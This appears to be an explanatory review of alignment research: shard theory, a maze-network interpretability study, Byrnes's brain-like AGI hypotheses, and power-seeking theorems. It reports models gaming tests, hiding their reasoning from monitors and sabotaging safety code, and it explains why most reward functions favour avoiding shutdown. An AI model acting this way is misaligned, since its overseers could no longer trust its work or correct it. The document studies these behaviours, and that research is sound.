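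David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) describes a research program on how rewards relate to the values that a person or machine learns. When Pope appeared on AXRP in June 2023, the host introduced the theory as a perspective focused on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. Pope and Turner study people because humans are the only general intelligences known to develop human values.

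### A baby and a pouch of juice

Pope and Turner assume that the fine wiring of the cortex starts out mostly random, that the brain constantly learns to predict what it will experience next, and that it does reinforcement learning, so thoughts and actions that lead to a reward become more likely in similar situations. Genes supply only simple reward circuits, such as one that responds to sugar when a baby is hungry. Genes can't directly make the baby want juice pouches, because the brain forms its concept of a juice pouch after birth, in a place that genes don't fix in advance.

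A liking for juice then develops in three steps.

1. A hungry baby happens to grab a pouch of apple juice and drinks. The sugar triggers a reward, which strengthens whatever the baby just did. The baby now tends to grab any pouch it sees.
2. The baby forms a rough model of the room. One day it turns around, sees the juice that was behind it, and drinks. The reward strengthens the habit of turning around when the baby believes there is juice behind it.
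3. The baby learns to plan. Its juice habits now make it more likely to choose plans that it expects to end in juice.

Together these habits form a juice shard, which is strongest in situations like those where juice was rewarding before. Pope and Turner describe active shards as "bidding" for plans, meaning each shard makes some plans more likely and others less likely.

The juice shard aims at juice rather than reward, and this distinction is important for alignment. When the reward arrived, the baby was thinking about juice, not its own reward circuit, so the reward strengthened thoughts about juice. If the baby grows up and someone offers to stimulate the sugar circuit with a wire, the juice shard counts against accepting, because a person with the wire would drink less juice. Turner concludes that reward is not what a trained system tries to get. Reward shapes the system's goals, much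 as a chisel shapes a statue, but those goals need not be about reward.

The same idea explains why some adults avoid the sweets aisle when shopping. Someone who simply weighed pleasure against health could walk down the aisle and decide not to buy any, but avoiding it makes sense if seeing sweets activates a shard that is otherwise inactive. But psychologists already knew about such habits, so explaining them is a weaker achievement than predicting something new.

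### Nine theses

Lawrence Chan, who coauthored the 2023 examination of natural abstractions, divided shard theory into nine theses in December 2022. Posting as LawrenceC, he warned that he was not a member of Turner's group and had probably misrepresented its beliefs in a few places. The last column of the table gives an assessment of whether each thesis is testable as worded.

| | Thesis | Testable as worded? |
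|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents are well described as collections of shards | No, because "shard" has no precise definition |
| 2 | Most shards aim at things in the agent's model of the world, such as juice, rather than at sensations | No, because it also requires a way to find "juice" inside the agent |
| 3 | Active shards influence plans in ways that past rewards have shaped | No, because the theory doesn't specify the planner or how influences combine |
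| 4 | Maximizing reward is a poor description of what a trained system pursues | Yes, for a given system, once someone sets a standard for "poor" |
| 5 | Goal-directed shards gain control over time | No, because "goal-directed shard" needs a definition |
| 6 | Final values depend heavily on the path of training and little on the network's design | Mostly, by comparing the behavior of separately trained systems |
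| 7 | Trainers can reliably shape final values by varying the rewards | Yes, if trainers name the expected values in advance |
| 8 | Goal misgeneralization is not a separate problem for alignment | Not directly, because it depends on whether trainers can shape values reliably |
| 9 | Shard theory is a good account of human values | Partly, because some of its assumptions about brains and genes are testable |

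*Goal misgeneralization* means that a system remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal its trainers did not intend. According to the eighth thesis, this will happen, but trainers who understand how shards form can still produce good values, even if the reward doesn't perfectly describe those values.

Chan had some evidence on the sixth and seventh theses from small networks that add numbers in clock arithmetic. A one-layer transformer solved the problem with three to five wave frequencies, while a simpler kind of network of similar size used up to 50, so a network's design can matter a great deal. The transformer's frequencies also varied with its random starting point, even when the data and its use in training were identical, which suggests that shaping networks reliably may be difficult. But a network that adds numbers has no obvious values, so neither result is strong evidence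 for or against the theses.

### What a definition would have to specify

The fifth thesis sounds like a prediction. Suppose that a shard for staying healthy steers someone away from candy stores. The candy shard is then rarely active, receives no further rewards, and loses influence. Chan sketched a simple model of this in which each shard i produces a number zᵢ, and the agent follows that shard with probability

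P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

If the two shards start with equal numbers, each determines the choice half the time. If each of five rewards then raises the health shard's number by 1 and the candy shard's number stays the same, the candy shard's probability falls to 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.7%.

This shows that the thesis is coherent, but the model assumes from the start that only the health shard gets stronger. To test the thesis on a real network, a researcher would need at least four things:

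1. A procedure for picking out shards, precise enough that two researchers would find the same ones.
2. A measure of how active each shard is in a given situation and how strongly it affects the choice of action.
3. A record of which past rewards strengthened each shard.
4. A test for which shards are goal-directed that doesn't depend on which of them eventually gained control.

There have been partial attempts. Thomas Kwa defined many of the theory's terms before criticizing a plan to align AI with it. Another proposal treats shards as separate computations that each add something to an action's score. In symbols, the probability of action a in situation s is

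π(a | s) = exp(Σᵢ gᵢ(s) · uᵢ(s, a)) / Z(s),

where gᵢ is how active shard i is, uᵢ is how strongly it favors the action, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The theory adds that most shards are inactive most of the time, so most of the gᵢ are close to zero.

The formula describes how influences combine, but it doesn't identify the shards, because one can write any network's scores as a sum in infinitely many ways. One reader asked whether the theory added anything to the fact that neural networks learn to respond to context. Turner agreed that it needed more precision and gave this as his reason for starting an experiment on a real network.

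### A mouse in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies in detail one of 15 networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. Turner proposed and supervised the project. Grants from the Long-Term Future Fund supported one coauthor and part of Turner's work.

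The network has 3.5 million parameters and takes a small color image of the maze as input. During training, the mouse always started at the bottom left, and the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 area at the top right. The network received a reward of 10 whenever the mouse reached the cheese. Training lasted 200 million steps and used 100,000 mazes. If the cheese is elsewhere after training, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right instead.

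In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), posted as TurnTrout, Turner invited readers to forecast his team's results before he published any, and promised to report the findings whether or not they fitted his hunches. The team had already finished its first round of experiments, and its members had recorded their own predictions along the way. But Turner published the questionnaire with the percentages blank and said the team's answers would come later. This is more than most projects do, but it doesn't provide a public record of what shard theory predicted.

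One prediction is fairly well documented. According to a forum post by Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), which has the same title as the later paper, Turner proposed only one behavioral experiment before the project began. It was meant to test whether the mouse is more likely to go for cheese that is closer in a straight line when the walking distance is the same. On a conventional account of reinforcement learning, only the number of steps should matter, because later rewards count for less. On the shard account, cheese that looks close should activate the cheese shard more strongly.

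The team analyzed 5,239 runs in mazes with a *decision square*, where the paths to the cheese and to the top right corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The table shows how much each distance contributed and whether, in 13 of Langosco's networks including this one, the mouse also went for the cheese less often as that distance grew.

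| Distance | Accuracy without it | Same effect in how many of 13 networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from the cheese to the top right corner | 75.9% | 13 |
| Steps from the decision square to the cheese | 81.9% | 13 |
| Straight line from the decision square to the cheese | 81.7% | 9 (no effect in three, opposite effect in one) |

The last row is the effect that Turner predicted. It adds only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy and is the least consistent of the three. Its published coefficient has the opposite sign in a larger model with six distances, although Mini and colleagues describe the sign as stable. They suspect that the effect is real but are more confident about the effect of the number of steps.

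Two other expectations failed. The team expected the mouse to be less likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was far from the top right corner, since that is less like the situations in which it was rewarded. Their first full analysis showed the opposite, which they said confused them. They had also expected to find one goal for the cheese and one for the corner, and for a while they dismissed mazes that didn't fit as exceptions. They later decided this was a mistake, because in some mazes the mouse goes to neither place.

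### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through, the network's calculations consist of 128 *channels*, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. The team looked through them and found 11 in which the high numbers move when the cheese does. To test whether these channels carry the cheese's location, they replaced the numbers in all 11 with those from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 11% of 200 cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

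A second measure was less convincing. When the team averaged over all positions in a maze, replacing the channels changed the action probabilities by 0.88% with the cheese in the same place and by 1.26% with the cheese at random places. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the changes were 0.60% and 0.54%. If the cheese channels carried only the cheese's location, the 0.88% change should have been close to zero. Turner found these results somewhat weaker than he expected, though the team may have picked channels that strongly affect behavior in general.

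When the team set just one of the 256 numbers in channel 55 to 5.5, the mouse often went to the matching place in the maze. The edit worked best for places near the mouse's usual route to the top right.

To measure this, the team calculated the average probability per step that the mouse would follow the direct path to a chosen square. In 13 by 13 mazes, this probability was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At 0.647 per step, the mouse has only about a 1.3% chance of completing a ten-step path without deviating. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the team did not find.

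The team could also suppress the pursuit of cheese. They ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and called the difference in its activations the *cheese vector*. When they subtracted this vector at every step, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese, but adding it did not make the mouse pursue the cheese more. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the mouse there, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away.

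### Shards or something simpler?

One reader asked why channel 55 counted as part of the mouse's motivation to get cheese, rather than its belief about where the cheese is. Much of the evidence fits the belief interpretation. Subtracting the cheese vector usually has the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position.

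The team answered that a motivation must ultimately consist of parts that are not motivations. By this reasoning, a circuit that draws the mouse toward wherever the cheese is counts as a motivation to get cheese. This is reasonable as philosophy, but it makes shards very easy to find. Any network that uses the cheese's location to choose a move will contain such a circuit, including a network that pursues only cheese.

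A 2024 follow-up provides better evidence. Researchers placed cheese in empty mazes and examined each layer of the network. Every layer contained information about whether cheese was present, but the cheese affected the mouse's behavior only in certain parts of the maze, as one would expect if cheese influences decisions only in certain contexts.

The straight-line effect also has a simpler explanation. The network is convolutional, so information spreads between neighboring patches of the image, one layer at a time. Nearby cheese might have more influence because information about it has less far to travel. One person who answered Turner's questionnaire predicted that straight-line distance would matter more than walking distance, and based much of their reasoning on the network's design rather than on shards. They had already talked to the team about its results, so this isn't a clean test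 either, but it shows that someone could reach Turner's prediction without his theory.

The study counts against the idea that the network has one fixed goal and discounts it by walking distance. Few people who followed the project seem to have believed that anyway. Another forecaster gave that idea a probability of 0.5% and put 99% on something weirder than either a single goal or several context-dependent ones.

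A more demanding test would use a better-trained system. One critic predicted that a slightly improved training process would produce a mouse that always goes for the cheese, and that the context-dependent effects would disappear. A proponent expected the effects to survive many such changes. This disagreement is measurable, and the critic suggested testing it with DreamerV3, a more sophisticated learning system.

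The maze study's most influential product was its editing technique. In January 2023, after seeing the cheese vector work in only a few mazes, Turner gave a 60% chance that similar arithmetic could quickly change a language model's values. He and others soon used the technique to steer GPT-2-XL and Llama 2. The forecast was good, but the technique's success isn't strong evidence for shard theory, because it requires only that networks represent things in a form that people can add and subtract.

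### Do trained systems pursue reward?

The mouse often walks past the only object it was ever rewarded for reaching. Chan had accepted before the study that such behavior occurs. The fourth thesis is the stronger claim that it is generally a mistake to think of trained systems as maximizing reward.

Chan disagreed, arguing that training favors systems that get more reward. A mouse can use "go to the top right" in place of "get the cheese" as long as the cheese is there. As designers train a system on more kinds of tasks, fewer substitutes will work in all of them, so a system that pursues reward itself has a growing advantage. Following Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, he compared reward maximization to Newtonian mechanics. Both are incomplete and sometimes badly wrong, but useful as first approximations.

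Defenders of the thesis replied that training can only strengthen behavior that actually occurs. If AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, could earn a million points by exploiting a glitch with 300 precise moves, it would almost certainly never stumble on the sequence, so training would never teach it. Future AI systems might also avoid some rewards because they foresee that they would come to want them, as many people do with cocaine.

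The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. One defender thought there was a 2 to 5% chance that trained agents would mainly pursue something very close to reward, but about a 60% chance that they would care about reward to some extent. The two sides therefore mostly disagree about how much these agents would care about reward compared with everything else they have learned to pursue.

Language models have since supplied more relevant evidence. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers described a reasoning model that learned to cheat while training on programming tasks. It made tests pass without solving the problem, for example by ending the program early, and it often stated this plan in its written reasoning. When the researchers penalized it for such thoughts, it learned to hide them and continued to cheat. Chan expected this kind of behavior, but it doesn't show that the model wanted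 reward, because a model that had simply learned to make tests pass would behave the same way.

An Anthropic study from November 2025, whose first author, Monte MacDiarmid, had also worked on the maze project, gets closer to separating the two. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned a reward. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging code for safety research. In another version, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but most of the other misbehavior disappeared.

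The reward favored the same cheating in both versions, yet the resulting models behaved very differently outside the training tasks. This supports the shard theorists' view that one can't work out a system's values from its reward function alone. Within the training tasks, though, the assumption that a model does whatever gets rewarded predicted the cheating quite well. Both results are compatible with Shah's comparison and suggest that this approximation fails mainly outside the situations a system was trained on.

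### Old ideas, genes and diamonds

A researcher who reviewed shard theory complained that almost none of its true claims were original and that its new claims were mostly confused. The reviewer argued that earlier work on the predictive brain, and on the mind as a collection of parts, already contained much of the theory, and that the new vocabulary made this work harder to find. The complaint has some merit. An older series of posts on "subagents" had already described parts of the mind sending competing bids to a mechanism that selects among them, as its author pointed out. Chan agreed that he should have reviewed those posts.

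Another reader saw a similar resemblance but drew the opposite conclusion. In the lamprey, a primitive fish, separate brain regions for actions such as fleeing and mating send signals to a structure called the striatum, which lets the strongest one through. The reader thought that Pope and Turner had rediscovered this mechanism, and that this made their theory more likely to be true. Both points can be right, since an unoriginal claim can still be true. But this evidence supports the older claim about brains, and applying that claim to AI systems requires separate evidence.

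The psychologist Geoffrey Miller based his critique on behavior genetics. Many human values, including political attitudes, are highly heritable, and he argued that this contradicts a theory in which people learn their values from experience and a few simple rewards. Proponents answered that mathematical ability is also heritable, although genes presumably don't encode algebra. Genes could influence what people come to value without specifying it, by affecting how quickly parts of the brain learn or how they are initially wired.

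This is a good answer to the claim that heritable values must be innate, because heritability measures how far genetic differences explain differences between people. But it also weakens the theory's practical promise. If small inherited differences in the learning process can push people toward different politics, an AI system that learns somewhat differently from humans might develop quite different values from similar experiences, which would count against the sixth and seventh theses.

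Nate Soares criticized Turner's most concrete alignment proposal, a sketch of how to train an AI system that cares about diamonds. He argued that rewarding a system only for approaching diamonds would not make it intelligent. Training it on harder tasks would, but the rewards for those tasks would also strengthen goals unrelated to diamonds. The system might also learn to value things that usually accompany diamonds, such as glitter. Once it could think about its own conflicting goals, the outcome would depend on exactly how it resolved them, and it could easily stop caring about diamonds.

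Turner's sketch has a partial answer, since he expected the shards of a reflective system to reach something like a bargain, in which each receives a share of the future according to its chances of winning a conflict. Even a diamond shard with only some influence could then lead the system to make many diamonds. But nobody has derived such a bargain from a model of how shards work. Pope and Turner's account of the baby doesn't explain it either, and a proponent admitted to being fairly ignorant about how more advanced shards would interact. Chan thought shards might just as well merge as compete. Soares's objection and Turner's answer both depend on how a collection of shards becomes a coherent agent, which is the least detailed part of the theory.

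### What shard theory rules out

Pope and Turner deny that their theory can explain everything. As an example, they invent the claim that people surrounded by tall sunflowers become timid and easier to sell to. Shards come from past rewards, and most people would never have been rewarded for being timid near sunflowers, so the theory predicts no such effect.

Some observations also count against the theory, at least in its simplest form. Rats that lack salt are drawn to signals of extremely salty water, and pregnancy hormones prepare a first-time mother to groom and care for her young as soon as they are born. A proponent conceded that theories positing more innate machinery predict both cases better. The simple version is therefore testable, and these cases suggest that it is incomplete.

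Other cases are less clear. When a reader asked how simple rewards could produce romantic jealousy, a proponent said they didn't know, then suggested that people might learn it from their culture or from the pain of ending up alone. Either could be true, but if culture can produce a shard without any identifiable reward, it could also produce one for sunflowers.

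## Brain-like AGI safety: hypotheses about the brain

Pope and Turner's story about the baby and the juice assumes that the cortex starts out mostly random. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, makes the same assumption but specifies which parts of the brain it covers. His 15-part series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, finished in 2022 and revised in January 2026, is mostly informal, but it names brain regions and describes what each does. Neuroscientists can therefore check much of it, though this wouldn't show whether future AI will work like a brain.

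### Learning and steering

Byrnes divides the brain according to whether each part *learns from scratch*. The outputs of a part that learns from scratch help the animal no more often than chance at first, and become useful only as the part learns during the animal's life. A neural network that starts with random weights learns from scratch, and so does a memory system, since a newborn has almost nothing to remember.

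In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes classifies more than 90% of the human brain by volume as learning from scratch, chiefly the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. He calls these parts the *Learning Subsystem*. Genes still provide the subsystem's learning rules, large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each area learns.

The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the *Steering Subsystem*. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes compares it to the lines in tax software that specify which forms each state requires. It contains fixed rules such as "when cold, get goosebumps" and the innate drives that make food rewarding and pain unpleasant. One circuit makes rats hungrier for salt if they have repeatedly run dangerously short of it. The simplest version of shard theory did not include such innate machinery.

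Another circuit makes a mouse run when a dark blob expands in the upper part of its view, since the blob may be a diving bird. Genes can't wire that circuit to a blob detector in the visual cortex, for the same reason they can't directly make a baby want juice pouches. Byrnes thinks this is why the brainstem has its own, cruder visual system, the superior colliculus.

The Steering Subsystem sends the Learning Subsystem rewards, error signals and commands that redirect attention or change the speed of learning. In return it receives predictions from what Byrnes calls *short-term predictors*, small groups of neurons that each learn which thoughts accompany a particular innate reaction. A predictor adjusts its connections to reduce

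error = actual reaction − predicted reaction.

Suppose the sight of a spider makes you jittery. The predictor for that reaction gradually learns to respond to cobwebs and the word "spider" as well. Its output can also trigger the reaction, so you get jittery when someone tells you there's a spider behind you. The Steering Subsystem still has no concept of a spider, but your learned concept can now trigger its reaction.

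### A circuit for compassion and spite

Social feelings are harder to explain because they depend on what another person feels, which no innate detector can sense directly. Byrnes proposed a four-step mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* in November 2024 and posted a third version of the preprint in May 2026.

1. Innate detectors for faces, voices and other signs of a person all switch on one signal in the Steering Subsystem, which Byrnes calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species).
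2. For a fraction of a second, this signal draws attention away from your own bodily sensations.
3. The part of the cortex that represents feelings is no longer tied to your body, so it settles on whatever fits the person you're looking at. If Zoe looks stressed, it represents stress.
4. A predictor that learned from your own stress detects this. Because the signal is on, the Steering Subsystem treats the stress as Zoe's.

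A further circuit turns the other person's feelings into motivation. Byrnes drew it as a diagram, which translates roughly into

r = c · a · f · p.

Here r is the reward you feel, and c is 1 when the signal is on and 0 when it is off. Your momentary arousal, a, reflects how much seems to be at stake. The number f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and p is how pleased the other person seems, which is negative if they seem displeased. So you feel good when a friend seems pleased and bad when an enemy does. If you feel equally friendly toward your boss and your neighbor, f is the same for both, but a is larger for your boss, so your boss's displeasure bothers you more. The product is a simplification, since Byrnes thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant by itself.

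The same circuit could also produce a desire to be admired. Eye contact strongly activates the detectors, and someone who makes eye contact with you is usually thinking about you. The circuit is therefore most active when the other person's pleasure or displeasure is about you, so you learn to want people to feel good about you in particular.

Byrnes calls the two-subsystem picture "rock-solid" in his mind, but describes his specific examples of social instincts as speculative and "oversimplified at best".

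### Is the cortex useless at birth?

Byrnes's claim about the cortex implies that if a newborn does something useful without having learned it, the brainstem or hypothalamus must be responsible. One clear case of the cortex controlling a useful, unlearned behavior would refute the claim as stated, while a careful search that found none would support it.

Byrnes states this consequence himself. For any apparent counterexample, he says to check whether the behavior is real, whether the infant learned it, and which part of the brain controls it. Even the first check can be difficult. Two respected books report that newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues, but newborns also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music.

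Some published evidence supports Byrnes. Blumberg and Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth, and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. He found their paper more than two years after he published his hypothesis. The paper is about movement, so it doesn't show that the cortex has no innate ability to process what a newborn sees or hears.

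A reader well versed in neuroscience cited recordings from the visual cortex of animals whose eyelids were sewn shut before they had seen anything. Some neurons already responded to lines at particular angles. Byrnes asked whether this would still happen without *retinal waves*, spontaneous activity in the retina that could give the cortex something to learn from before the eyes open. The reader answered that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex about as much as being born without eyes. Mice with abnormal waves also fail to track moving patterns.

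That answer supports Byrnes's hypothesis, because it suggests that the cortex needs activity to organize itself. But it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since an animal could have learned in the womb almost any ability it has at birth. A stricter experiment would block both sight and retinal waves, then test for useful behavior that depends on the visual cortex. Finding neurons that respond to angled lines would not refute the hypothesis, because Byrnes's claim is about outputs that help the animal.

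Byrnes has narrowed the claim since 2022. His first version covered 96% of the brain, but in 2024 he removed the thalamus and a region called the pallidum. He also allows for minor exceptions, without specifying how many he would accept. His confidence comes mainly from having used the hypothesis for years to explain facts about psychology and the brain. This is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because he chose the facts and judged the explanations himself.

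Neuroscientists rarely discuss the question in these terms. Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist, has endorsed the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, while Byrnes expects evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker to disagree strongly.

### The search for a social signal

The hypothesis that one signal marks "thinking of a conspecific" is more specific, and Byrnes suggested how to look for that signal. Researchers would first find an innate detector, such as the one for faces, then trace its outputs and study each target in turn. He tentatively guesses that the signal comes from a cell group in the medial preoptic hypothalamus.

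The best confirmation would be a group of cells that respond whether an animal sees, hears or smells another member of its species, and also when it has reason to expect one that isn't there. Activating these cells should briefly weaken the influence of the animal's own bodily sensations on its cortex. If the detectors for sight, sound and smell led to separate circuits with no common target, there would be no shared signal. If shared cells existed but switching them off didn't change the animal's reactions to others' feelings, that would cast serious doubt on Byrnes's account of compassion. He describes the search but doesn't say which results would make him abandon the idea.

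No one appears to have run this experiment. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a sympathetic essay by a researcher who has worked on related ideas since 2016, collects the nearest evidence. Catherine Dulac's lab at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus involved in loneliness and the urge to seek company, and David Anderson's lab at Caltech found another that helps control mating. A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one might expect if these regions hold many specialized innate rules.

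These findings support the idea of a complex Steering Subsystem, but they don't show that it reads other animals' feelings in the way Byrnes proposes. Experiments in which rats free trapped companions, but only those they feel friendly toward, don't show this either, because, as Byrnes points out, the rats might simply find happy squeaks rewarding. The essay describes his theory as "far from validated in its details" and testing it without a better map of the brain as "something of a fishing expedition". Byrnes hopes that a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain is only years away.

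One of Byrnes's predictions would be much easier to test. In a footnote, he suggests that people with naturally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, should care more about status relative to compassion than other people do. He says he didn't check this and doesn't consider it a strong prediction. Researchers could compare arousal measurements with questionnaires about both motives, but a negative result would be weak evidence because he expects many other factors to matter.

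### Diagrams, pseudocode and a deliberate gap

Byrnes wants to explain social instincts in pseudocode, a readable outline of a program, and to show how neurons carry it out. So far he has mostly drawn diagrams. The short-term predictor would be easy to program because it is close to a standard learning algorithm, but the 2024 sketch doesn't include a simulation of the compassion circuit. Simulating it would require specifying how the brain decides who is a friend, which Byrnes mostly attributes to other instincts he hasn't worked out.

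The closest working model came from other researchers, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, who proposed a computational account in 2012 of how infants learn to recognize hands. It starts with an innate detector for one object moving another, which labels the likely mover as a hand. Because people tend to look at their hands, the model can then learn to tell where someone is looking. This shows how a system can learn a more complex concept from a crude innate signal, but the model doesn't cover feelings.

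Byrnes deliberately doesn't specify how the cortex learns, and he wishes everyone would stop trying to find out until there has been much more progress on safety. He thinks those details would do a lot to make AI powerful and very little to make it safe. One reader disagreed, saying it would already help to know whether the brain uses something like gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by small corrections. Byrnes replied that anyone who understood the details would be close to building dangerous AI, so safety work that needs them should wait until then. This precaution is reasonable if he is right about the danger, but it means nobody can simulate the most important part of his framework.

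### From brains to machines

Byrnes bases his argument about AI on the claim that human intelligence comes mainly from one large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centered on the cortex. He expects that someone will eventually reverse-engineer this algorithm or invent something similar. The result would be a reinforcement learning agent that builds a model of the world, makes plans and learns from rewards. Its programmers would have to write the reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that reliably makes a very capable agent care about people.

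Byrnes argues that kindness won't appear automatically in AI, because some highly capable people seem to lack the usual social instincts. Programmers could leave those instincts out and still get an intelligent machine.

Parts of this argument could hold even if Byrnes is wrong about the brain. The reader who raised the evidence on vision still doubted that the cortex starts out random, but agreed that a program that learns from scratch could end up working much like a brain. Conversely, even if experiments confirmed every circuit Byrnes has drawn, engineers might never build anything similar.

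Confirming the compassion circuit would not solve alignment either. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes considers two plans, shaping an AI system's desires directly or giving it a reward function based on human social instincts, and thinks both have severe problems. His biggest concern about the second is that these instincts may produce good behavior only in an agent that thinks at human speed and lives in a human society where no one has too much power.

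### The case of language models

Today's leading AI systems are language models, which learn mostly by predicting text and then receive further training, including reinforcement learning. Asterisk acknowledges that Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety if larger versions of these systems can reach AGI.

Byrnes argues that nobody knows what form AGI will take, so some researchers should prepare for the brain-like case, which gets far less attention than language models. He also expects language models to stop improving before they meet his definition of AGI, though in December 2025 he acknowledged that they hadn't stopped yet.

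Byrnes's prediction that language models will plateau is hard to test because it gives no date or measure. In 2026 language models helped prove the natural-latents conjecture and improved an infra-Bayesian algorithm, which is evidence against an early plateau in mathematics. Byrnes could reply that his standard is much higher, something like a new intelligent species that could run the world by itself.

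In *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026), Byrnes argues more precisely that a model can't acquire continual learning, the ability to gain new knowledge and skills throughout its working life, just by imitating the outputs of people who have it. When a reader objected that current language models also undergo reinforcement learning, he conceded that he had been "a bit sloppy" in moving between claims, but he stood by the narrower one about imitation.

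One way to test that claim would be to take a model trained only by imitation, freeze its weights and give it months of experience in a field absent from its training data. If it kept building new skills on earlier ones, as a person does, Byrnes would be wrong. *Prosaic continual learning* describes a weaker possibility, in which models get much of the benefit of continual learning by keeping notes, and predicts that this will become quite useful during 2026 and 2027. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, regards the lack of continual learning as a major obstacle, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is more optimistic.

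Engineers might also retrain a model repeatedly on its own recent experience. Byrnes leaves open whether that could work, but says the learning would then come from the retraining program rather than from imitation. If it did work, his narrow claim would still hold, but engineers would have less reason to copy the brain. *My research agenda and work*, by another alignment researcher, argues that the most likely route to AI capable of taking control is language models with added systems for continual learning and for managing their own work, though something like Byrnes's scenario could overtake them. Such a system would keep changing after release, so Byrnes's work on how goals hold up under continual learning could apply to it even if his neuroscience did not.

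## Is it too early to formalize?

Shard theory still has no precise definition of a shard, and Byrnes has a diagram of the compassion circuit but no simulation. The most charitable explanation is that such gaps are normal in young research. Researchers have to find out which concepts matter before they can define them well, and a definition chosen too early might commit them to the wrong idea. Wentworth has defended this position in the most detail.

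### Waiting for the right formality

In their 2023 examination of natural abstractions, Chan, Lang and Jenner asked Wentworth to give more precise statements and more proofs after introducing an idea. He answered that researchers should add formality only when it is the right formality. He expected to replace one of his theorems about infinite systems, so he wrote sketches rather than a complete proof, with about as much detail as he thought would carry over to the final theory.

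Wentworth also thought academia rewards making work defensible far more than is good for finding the truth. In his view, academics add convenient assumptions to get a complete proof, even if those assumptions match reality badly, and they prefer an experiment whose result is hard to dispute to one that would teach them more. He saw little point in making it easy for others to find mistakes in parts of the formalism he already doubted.

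One of the three critics replied and agreed with much of this. The critic had included some material in past papers only to make them easier to defend, and all three had advised newcomers to work on open conceptual problems, such as finite systems, rather than on further formalization. But the critic thought the best level of precision for finding the truth was higher than Wentworth's. The critic argued that researchers can avoid an obsession with rigor, and that they also risk the opposite problem of always thinking about important problems without ever getting a concrete result that anyone can use.

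Both sides therefore agree that rigorous work on the wrong definition is mostly wasted. They disagree about how often precision leads people to the wrong questions. The critic also conceded that different levels of precision might suit different people.

Part of the dispute was about how Wentworth described his progress. The critic hadn't realized from Wentworth's posts that he considered the mathematics provisional, because Wentworth had described the core theory as "80% nailed down". Both positions are hard to defend together, because if most of the theory was settled, its definitions would have been ready for full proofs.

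Later events support each side on one point. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 theorems about natural latents don't use the Telephone theorem or the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, so the full proofs that Chan and Lang wrote in 2023 did not contribute directly to them, as one would expect from Wentworth's principle. But Harwood and Gillen could refute the resampling theorem because it included an exact bound that anyone with a computer could test. A vaguer claim that resampling roughly preserves redundancy might have gone unrefuted for years.

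### Three desserts and a theorem

Before shard theory, Turner took an informal argument about AI and formalized it early. In 2008 Steve Omohundro had conjectured that highly intelligent systems would seek power whatever their final goals, because power helps with nearly all of them. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned a version of this conjecture into theorems. Turner was then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, his four coauthors were also at universities, and the paper appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, so the work is a comparison case rather than a sixth independent framework.

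The theorems concern an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent an action for every state, and an *optimal* policy collects as much reward as possible.

*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's informal account of the work, gives a small example. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the kind of environment just described.) The agent can eat candy or wait. If it waits, it can then eat chocolate or hug a friend. Each of these three endings lasts forever, so only the ending matters for an agent that maximizes its average reward over time.

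There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three endings. Candy gets the 3 in two of them, and chocolate or the hug gets it in the other four, so waiting is optimal in those four.

The theorem generalizes this count. In a simplified form that covers only permanent endings, let A and B be two sets of endings that the agent can reach, and suppose that swapping the names of some states would turn B into part of A. Then, for any reward function,

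number of rearrangements with the best ending in A ≥ number with the best ending in B,

where a rearrangement gives the same rewards to different states, and ties don't count. Here A is chocolate and the hug, and B is candy. The proof takes three steps.

1. Start with any rearrangement in which candy has the highest reward.
2. Swap the rewards of candy and chocolate. Chocolate now has the highest reward, so waiting is optimal.
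3. Different starting rearrangements lead to different results, so waiting must be optimal at least as often as candy. The cases where the hug is best put waiting ahead.

If shutdown replaces candy, and 999 other endings replace chocolate and the hug, then shutdown is best in only one of every 1,000 rearrangements. In this sense, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

Turner and colleagues also defined power, as the average amount of future reward that an agent could get from a state across many possible reward functions:

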